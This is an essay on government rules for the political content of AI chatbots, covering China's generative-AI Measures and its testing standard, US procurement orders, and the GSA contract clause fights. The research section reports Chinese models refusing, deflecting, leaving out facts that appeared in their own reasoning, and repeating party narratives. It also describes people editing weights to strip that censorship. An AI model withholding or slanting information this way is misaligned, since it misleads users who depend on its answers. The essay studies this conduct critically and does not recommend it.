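# Should governments mandate the political content of AI models?

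## What governments have required of AI models

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer prompts in ordinary language. People use them to ask about elections, summarize the news and draft speeches, all of which require a model to handle political disputes in some way. Governments have begun to set rules on how models do this. Since August 2023, China has required every AI service open to the public to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes prosperity, democracy, the rule of law, patriotism and friendship. In the United States, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order does not apply to models that companies sell to other customers.

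Defenders of such rules cite national sovereignty or a government's freedom to choose what it buys. Critics say the rules amount to censorship or force companies to produce speech the state prefers. Much of this argument depends on who must follow a rule, what it forbids, and what happens to a company that breaks it.

### How political content enters a model

A developer first trains an LLM to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, and the model absorbs the opinions, framings and gaps in that collection, even if nobody intends it. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to shape how it answers. People write sample answers or rate the model's attempts, and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. Someone has to decide what the raters should prefer when a prompt concerns abortion or immigration, and any choice has political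 content.

The developer can also steer the finished model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. Filters are separate programs that block a prompt before the model receives it or remove an answer before the user sees it. Many products also fetch documents from the web or a database for the model to draw on, so the choice of sources also affects its answers.

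How a political lean enters a model affects which rules can address it. A ban on deliberate slant covers a partisan system prompt but largely misses a lean that came from the training text. A disclosure requirement works well for a system prompt, which anyone can read, but badly for training data, which is too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. A rule about the model's answers covers a lean from any source, but it requires someone to measure the slant of those answers.

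### Mandates, purchases and pressure

Governments have used three means to control what AI models say, including general mandates and procurement conditions. A general mandate is a rule on content that binds every service offered to the public. A company that breaks it faces legal penalties and, in the end, exclusion from the market. A procurement condition is a requirement that a product must meet for the government to buy it. It binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, and a company that doesn't meet it can lose a contract or payment under one.

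Jawboning is informal official pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries. It is not legally binding, but companies may comply because of what the official might do next. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and demanded internal records. No law required a particular ranking, but a company might still change its chatbot's answer to avoid trouble with an official who can sue it.

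### China's general mandate

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by seven central government agencies in July 2023, took effect on 15 August. Article 4(1) requires both providers and users of AI services to uphold the core socialist values. It also prohibits content that other laws already ban, including incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The prohibitions on "harming the nation's image", undermining "social stability", and "fake and harmful information" are far more open to interpretation.

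The duty to uphold a set of values is unusual because it is a positive one. A company can comply with a prohibition by having its model decline to answer, but this duty seems to require something of the answers the model does give. The Measures also require providers to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data, and to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex and other traits in algorithm design and data selection. They contain no rule for cases where accuracy conflicts with the official values.

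Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those a provider offers through a programming interface. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so the Measures don't stop a Chinese firm from running an unfiltered model in its own laboratory. Article 20 allows the internet regulator to have "technical measures" applied to a service from abroad that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it.

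Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The article sets no deadline, but in practice regulators have required clearance before a service opens to the public, and a technical standard specifies what companies must test. After launch, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter. Inspectors can require providers to explain their training data and the rules workers used to label it. Penalties follow existing cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

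### Where the American dispute came from

In the equity and civil rights section of his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden directed the Justice Department to coordinate enforcement of existing law against discrimination involving AI. He also told the Labor Department to issue guidance on hiring by federal contractors and the Housing Department to issue guidance on tenant screening. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued a memo on the agencies' own use of AI. Before an agency relied on AI for decisions that affect people's rights, such as policing, hiring or benefits, it had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups. It also had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that reduced equity. Another memo that autumn extended these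 duties to federal contracts.

These rules applied to agencies and, through contracts, to their vendors. Biden also required developers of the most powerful models to file reports, but the reports covered security and dangerous capabilities.

The subject became famous in February 2024, when users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked for pictures of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers and got people of the wrong race or sex. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, describes the episode without naming Google and attributes it to training that put "DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy.

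Those who consider Biden's policy an ideological mandate can point out that equity is a contested political goal, and that the OMB memo went beyond unlawful discrimination to cover disparities that merely reduced equity. A developer hoping for federal business had reason to build that goal into its products. Trump describes DEI in AI as suppressing facts about race and sex and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Gemini's pictures look like what one would expect such a program to produce.

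Biden's defenders say he applied existing laws. The Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, and since 1971 the Supreme Court has accepted that a hiring test with unjustified unequal effects can be illegal even if no one intended to discriminate. Nothing in the guidance prescribed how a chatbot should answer questions about race or how an image generator should depict Vikings. The dates don't fit the accusation well either, since OMB issued its memo about five weeks after Google had withdrawn the images.

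The policy's defenders have the stronger argument about what a model may say. The policy did carry contested values, as critics charge, but they applied to decisions about people, and Google's mistake was by its own account a product decision. The Trump administration's changes support this reading. In April 2025 its OMB rescinded the Biden memos and, as Mintz's *OMB Issues New Guidance for the Federal Government’s Use of AI* (2025) notes, replaced their tiers of risk with a single "high-impact" category. That category, which the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) reproduces, still covers AI with significant effects on civil rights, housing, credit and employment. The new policy dropped the word "equity", but the department's own impact assessments must still address civil rights and bias testing.

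### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to procure only LLMs built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

Truth-seeking means a model is "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

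Under the order, ideological neutrality has two parts. LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas", and the order gives DEI as its example. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are otherwise "readily accessible" to the user.

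The word "intentionally" seems to exempt a lean that the model picked up from raw text without anyone wanting it. The exception lets a model write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one, and lets a developer build in its own judgment if the user can readily find out about it. Trump also told OMB to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. These provisions make the order look closer to a labeling rule than to a ban, but its singling out of DEI is evidence against that reading. The order calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no dogma from any other part of the political spectrum. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, described the order as mainly aimed at DEI.

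According to the order, the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market. Trump instructed OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, which include intelligence and weapons systems. Agencies enforce the order through contracts. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the costs of removing the model.

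### What vendors must hand over

On 11 December 2025, OMB's director issued instructions for carrying out the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the order's neutrality principle but leaves out the reference to DEI. Axios observed that the word "woke" appears only where the memo cites the order's title.

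Most of the memo concerns paperwork. For every LLM purchase an agency must request:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses of the product;
- model, system or data cards, which are summaries of training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a channel through which users can report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The last of these would reveal adjustments for both Chinese and European markets. The agency can also request the results of bias tests, including prompt pairs, in which a tester makes the same request from opposite political sides. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained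 model.

Vought set no minimum score and no official test of neutrality. Each agency decides from the documents whether a model complies. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages compliance there "to the extent practicable". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and will lapse after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

Because so much was left open, agencies could decide for themselves what the requirements meant. In May 2026 the Department of Energy adopted a contract clause under which a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This is stricter than Trump's order. The clause keeps the word "intentionally" only in a ban on partisan framing, and it makes an exception only when a user explicitly requests a particular perspective, so a developer cannot comply simply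 by disclosing its judgments. Taken literally, the clause is also hard to reconcile with truth-seeking, because a correct answer about vaccines or an election count disfavors somebody's viewpoint. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and fix at their own expense any problems the government finds. If they do not, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions, note the failure in the company's performance record or terminate the contract. The clause does not apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories.

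### The fight over the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that much of the federal government buys through, so its terms matter more than any single department's. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, copied the order's neutrality principle, including its mention of DEI, but dropped the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily find. The draft also barred systems from refusing government requests based on the company's own discretionary policies.

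GSA (2026) dropped that refusal provision from the revised draft it published for comment in June, but it made the neutrality requirement stricter. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, and that GSA listed the ways ideological content might get in: selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts and other configuration choices.

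Contractors replied that they could not promise this. Many of them resell or build on a model that another company trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's "probabilistic AI system", and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, said the principles were infeasible to implement. Civil liberties groups objected to the standard itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn asked GSA to delete the "ill-defined" requirements (EPIC, 2026).

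The companies' point about control is sound for resellers but weaker for developers, who choose the fine-tuning and the system prompt. GSA largely gave way in its final text, as described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Clause effective 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers |
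| Ideological content | No manipulation in favor of dogmas such as DEI | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogma"; DEI not named | Ban on embedding ideological judgments removed |
| Government tests | Own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Own benchmarks, disclosed only if the government acts on them | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
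| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs | Capped at a share of contract value that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to GSA's changes to its AI acquisitions clause and took the changes as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But contractors must still supply, on request, documents and test methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", though GSA has deleted the content of that term from the clause. The clause also does not define "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could decide that some content is ideological and refuse to work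 with a company because of it.

That worry seems reasonable. Contractors now have fewer obligations than under either draft, while the government can still run its own tests and suspend a model at any time. The final wording is also hard to reconcile with Trump's order, which calls for terms on both principles in every LLM contract. Agencies may add their own clauses to close the gap, as the Department of Energy has done.

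The clause applies when the government buys an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature, but not to tools that contractors use only internally. GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for the time being. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), reported that formal rulemaking would follow and that GSA had scheduled the clause to be added to its standing supply contracts on 6 November 2026.

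### The Pentagon's instructions

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier barred the military from using AI models whose ideological "tuning" gets in the way of objective answers. Responding in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton accepted that military AI needs accurate outputs, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targeting priorities.

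In a memo of 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The memo supplies templates for choosing the documents a vendor must provide, soliciting bids and writing the contract. Harper reports no separate rule for national security systems, so OMB's exemption presumably still governs them. For other systems, each component of the department may adapt the language to the context and risk of its purchase. An Army office that buys a logistics assistant and a Navy office that buys a recruiting chatbot may therefore hold their vendors to different wordings of ideological neutrality.

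## The sovereignty defense and the evidence from China

China's government defends its control of online content by appealing to national sovereignty. In a 2010 white paper, it declared that the internet inside Chinese territory falls under Chinese jurisdiction, and its diplomats now apply this idea to AI. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The ministry also opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion" or for intervening in other countries' "social systems and social order". At the United Nations in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked that global AI governance uphold "sovereign equality", according to the ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025).

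Chinese academics are blunter about foreign values. In *The Generation and Elimination of Hallucinations in AI-enabled Ideological and Political Education*, Yang warns that models relying too heavily on overseas text tend toward "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Yang says such models could become "Trojan Horses" for Western values.

The sovereignty defense makes three claims: a state may govern information on its territory, foreign models carry foreign values, and AI that sways opinion at scale threatens social stability. Each could be true without the others, and each has its own critics.

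### The argument and its critics

Almost every state governs some information on its territory. Germany punishes Holocaust denial. Critics of China's rules object that a government's authority over speech depends on the consent of its citizens, who in China have never been able to vote the Communist Party out. Defenders can reply that the regulator took public comments on its draft AI rules in 2023 and softened them, and that about 90% of Chinese people tell pollsters they support the party. But a 2020 survey by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, which used a method that hid individual answers, found support of between 50% and 70%. That is still a majority, but people who can't freely read criticism of a government are poorly placed to consent to its control of criticism. Sovereignty is mainly a claim against other states, so it gives China a reason to reject American rules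 for Chinese chatbots but does little to settle what Beijing owes the chatbots' users.

Some evidence supports the claim about foreign values. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models from different regions and finds that a model's region of origin influences how it rates political figures. Critics reply that people have a right to encounter foreign values. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so it isn't fully bound. That is a good answer to the charge that China broke a treaty, but it doesn't address the moral objection that people should be free to encounter foreign values. Defenders can add that Article 19 permits restrictions that are necessary for national security or public order.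 However, the UN committee that interprets the covenant said in 2011 that a state may not block material solely because it criticizes the government or the political system. China's ban on "harming the nation's image" would be hard to fit within that limit.

One argument for China's law is that it protects stability, since false rumors can set off violence and a chatbot can repeat one to millions of people. Human Rights in China objects in *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* that the law protects the party instead of the public, because it leads developers to restrict topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. The official reply is that party leadership keeps the country stable, so protecting the party also protects the public. No evidence could count against that reply if it is true by definition, but if it is a factual claim, one can test it by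 checking what the rules make models refuse. A rule against disorder should stop incitement but mostly allow peaceful political discussion.

### How a developer complies

The duty to uphold the core socialist values is too vague to test directly, but the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turns it into counts and percentages. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft this national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing that public services must complete.

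The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them make up the category of content that violates the core socialist values, and these closely follow the prohibitions in the 2023 Measures, from subversion to harming the national image. Nothing in the list requires an answer to promote patriotism or any other official value, so for testing purposes the positive duty amounts to a set of prohibitions.

Compliance begins with the training data. A developer samples each source, such as a website or purchased dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer samples the data again and then filters all of it using keywords, human checks or classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). Developers may use foreign text in a "reasonable" combination with domestic text. The Chinese word for "foreign" here also covers Hong Kong,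 Macao and Taiwan.

The developer also builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks, and updates it every week. It can fine-tune the model on sample answers labeled for safety, and a reviewer must approve each one. Once the service is running, the developer screens what users type and can suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

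For testing, the developer assembles three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky content. The second has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it must not refuse. The third bank has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
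|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of forbidden content | 160 |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

Under these pass marks, a model could give forbidden answers to about half the political questions in the main test and still pass, if it answers everything else correctly. Suppose the main bank has 2,000 questions, with only the required minimum of 50 for each political risk. That makes 400 political questions, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. The model may fail 100 questions, and the standard sets no separate pass mark for politics. The refusal test is much stricter, because the model may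 answer only 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to refuse.

The limit on refusals also prevents a developer from complying by having its model decline every question about China. The model has to discuss the political system and party history without harming the national image, which gives the developer a reason to train it to give evasive or official-sounding answers.

Regulators also test models themselves. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China required companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to submit models for questioning, much of it about sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. It's less clear how strictly officials enforce the standard. The editors of its English translation doubt that officials can enforce the more demanding parts, given how fast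 Chinese companies release new models.

### Refusals, omissions and false statements

A model can withhold information by refusing to answer, by leaving out the important part, or by saying something false. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured refusals and inaccurate answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. They drew the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media.

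When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese and foreign models differed less consistently in accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts entirely, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the foreign models' range of 6% to 10%. This measure also counts both omissions and false statements. One Chinese model described internet censorship as management "in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites. Another called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist. The false answer about Liu could be censorship or an ordinary error by a model with little information about him.

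Omission is easier to establish when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers. The model seldom refused outright, but its answers often left out material that had appeared in its reasoning, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or mobilization. A lack of knowledge can't explain these omissions, because the model had just produced the missing information. On some topics, the answers also used more of the vocabulary of official outlets such as *People's Daily*.

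The US standards institute NIST tested models for false or misleading statements. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. The rates were modest, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) used a larger set of questions and found that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. NIST is not a neutral judge, and the US commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates", but its results are consistent with the academic work.

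Users can't reliably avoid censorship by writing in English. Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and got almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

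### What the models are guarding against

Chinese and foreign models differ in many ways besides the law that governs them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by giving the same model requests that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics, in matching versions set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

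Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign country and 28% of those about the invented place. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The requests also varied in whether they merely expressed an opinion or asked for help in organizing other people. The Chinese models refused:

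- 24% of requests to express support for the government;
- 42% of requests to criticize it;
- 54% of requests to organize people in its favor;
- 66% of requests to organize people against it.

Requests to organize something apolitical raised refusals by only 8 percentage points. This is strong evidence against the claim that the rules simply keep public order. A peaceful pro-government rally doesn't threaten anyone's safety, and writing a criticism doesn't involve organizing people. The results fit better with critics' charge that the rules protect the party's monopoly on political organization.

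A defender could reply that the state never asked for so much. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism and concentrate on collective action, partly because complaints help rulers spot problems. Developers may go further out of caution, since a forbidden answer can get them into more trouble than an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues found some support for this. When they asked the models to classify requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that cooperated classified 95% of the plain criticism as not mobilizing anyone. The models could distinguish criticism from mobilization but often refused requests for criticism anyway. Even so, the state wrote the vague prohibitions and set the penalties that encourage this caution.

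Testers who count only refusals will miss part of the effect. The models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. One would expect this from developers who must limit both refusals and forbidden content.

### Could the training data explain it?

Decades of censorship have removed much political material from the Chinese internet, so a model might repeat the official line because it learned from what was left. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens. The researchers found 3.1 million documents in a widely used collection of Chinese training text that shared long passages with articles the state had scripted or promoted. These made up 1.6% of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among those naming certain leaders or political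 institutions. The researchers then trained an American model, Llama 2, on 6,400 scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

American chatbots show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues had people compare answers from commercial models without knowing the original language, and these raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China in 75% of cases. This weakens the Trojan Horse argument because, although foreign models do carry values, an American chatbot tends to give friendlier answers about Beijing in Chinese than in English.

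Training data can't account for everything. A model trained only on censored text should lack facts or repeat official phrases, but it has no obvious reason to draft a petition for Canada and refuse the same petition for China. Pan and Xu also found that Chinese and foreign models differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which is hard to explain by general differences in data, technology or customers. Chinese law isn't the only source of caution about China. In Liu and colleagues' test, American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country, though 23% is far below 86%.

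None of these studies proves that the law caused the refusals. Pan and Xu say so, and their only before-and-after evidence is that ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in their study released before the Measures took effect, refused least. There is still a good case that the law caused them, because the national standard directs developers to produce refusals of this kind and includes tests to check that they have.

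### Whether censorship survives a download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models without the company's filters, which removes some of the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error messages to sensitive prompts about Taiwan, a sign that a filter on the server had stopped them before they reached the model. But DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over even to smaller models trained on R1's outputs, so at least part of it lies in the weights.

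Outsiders can reduce this censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that cut R1's political refusals, with little loss of ability, by fine-tuning it on factual answers to suppressed questions or editing the weights most associated with censorship. But in tests for *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant. Developers can easily spot a refusal and train it away, but they may not notice a slanted account of history.

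China's foreign ministry wants AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve, yet Chinese companies export models that still carry Chinese political limits. If an American model in China is an intrusion of foreign values, then DeepSeek in Sweden seems to be one too.

### Russia, India and Taiwan

President Vladimir Putin made a similar case for Russia in November 2023. He said that Western models often ignore or "cancel" Russian culture and that a foreign monopoly on the technology would be unacceptable. A 2022 decree had already made protecting "traditional values" a goal of state policy. These values include patriotism, the strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, and the decree names the United States as one of the threats to them.

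Russia's home-built models do little to support the sovereignty defense, because they often refuse to answer questions about political figures, and users learn nothing about Russian culture from a refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and found very high refusal rates in Russian for Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT. Some refusals may only mean that a model didn't recognize the person. Russia had no law on chatbot answers like China's at the time, but its criminal penalties for "discrediting" the army gave companies good reason to avoid politics.

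India's case shows that an elected government can also be tempted to control what AI models say about politics. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March, weeks before a general election, the technology ministry issued an advisory that told platforms to get government permission before offering "unreliable" or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Startups and lawyers protested. Chandrasekhar said that startups were exempt, and on 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement. The new advisory still required platforms to label unreliable models and warned against bias and threats to the electoral process.

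Indian voters had chosen their government, so the objection about consent is much weaker there. The objection about protecting rulers still applies, because the dispute began with an unflattering answer about the prime minister. India's open debate helped undo the worst parts of the advisory within two weeks, while Chinese companies and users have no comparable way to challenge a rule.

Taiwan has a stronger reason than most to worry about foreign values, since Beijing claims the island. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, withdrew an experimental model that gave China's national day as its own. Researchers had fine-tuned it partly on data from China. The government was already paying for an alternative, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), which it released in April 2024. Its developers further trained Meta's Llama models on text in the traditional characters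 used in Taiwan, including material from government agencies and local media.

A government can fund a model without restricting what other models say. Taiwan's government makes political choices when it selects the text for TAIDE, and it could abuse that power, but a user who distrusts TAIDE's answers can compare them with those of ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025 on security grounds, but left private citizens free to use it. China's mandate removes that choice because every chatbot lawfully open to the public must follow the same political limits.

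Public funding also has limits. TAIDE is small next to the leading commercial models, and it still depends on an American company's weights. A state that wants its language and history well represented may have to keep paying for years without knowing whether people will use the model. But if the worry really is that foreign models neglect local values, a government can address it through public funding without restricting what else people read.

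## The purchasing defense and the free-speech objection in the United States

China's rules bind every chatbot open to the public, while Trump's order binds only companies that want federal business. Defenders of the order argue that a government may choose what it buys, that the order covers only what the government buys, and that it favors no political viewpoint. They therefore don't have to show that a government may control what citizens read.

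### Choosing what to buy

An agency that buys history textbooks for its staff can turn down one it considers slanted, and the author has no right to a sale. Much of what a federal LLM writes is also the government's own speech. If the Social Security Administration puts a chatbot on its website, the public will take its answers as the agency's own. The First Amendment doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself, so it can fund a campaign against smoking without funding one that promotes it. Even critics of the administration accept much of this. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government itself buys.

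The government has less freedom to control content when a federal program pays for other people's speech. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws. The Court reasoned that those lawyers spoke for their clients rather than the government. Rules on the political content of a chatbot that a federal program supplied to legal-aid clients might raise the same problem.

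The claim that the order is neutral is much weaker, because the order singles out DEI. Courts would normally strike down a law that treated private speech differently depending on the opinion it expressed, which is called viewpoint discrimination. That matters less here because the government may favor a viewpoint in its own speech. The order can probably survive in court without being neutral, but defending it on that ground means accepting that any administration, including the next one, may buy models that suit its politics.

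### Conditions that reach past the purchase

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use benefits or contracts to make recipients give up rights that it could not directly order them to give up. Two Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limit lies.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred family-planning clinics from counseling patients about abortion within a federally funded project. The clinics could still give that advice in a separate program with other money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared alienating them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may define the program it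 pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. He reasoned that the requirement did control outside speech, because a group could not profess the government's view when spending federal money and disown it elsewhere.

A contract that limits the political content of the model delivered to the Treasury resembles the funding condition the Supreme Court upheld in *Rust*. If the contract also covered the vendor's public chatbot, or required the company to renounce DEI, it would resemble the condition the Court struck down in *Alliance for Open Society*. Trump's order applies only to the LLMs that agencies buy, so its conditions are the kind *Rust* permits.

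Critics object that this distinction means little when one model serves everybody. Training a leading model is very expensive, so a developer that must change its training data or fine-tuning for a federal customer may find it cheapest to make the change for all customers. The public would then get answers shaped by a federal contract.

One reply is that vendors can supply a separate version. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). These models have different safeguards and looser usage rules than the commercial ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.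 Claude Gov shows that a large developer can serve the government separately, but it is evidence about safeguards rather than political slant. A separate system prompt costs almost nothing, while removing a political lean from the model itself takes more training, which a small vendor may not be able to afford.

Vendors can also disclose their choices, as Trump's order allows, and keep selling the same model to everyone. That answers much of the free-speech objection, but only where the contract permits it, and the Department of Energy's clause does not.

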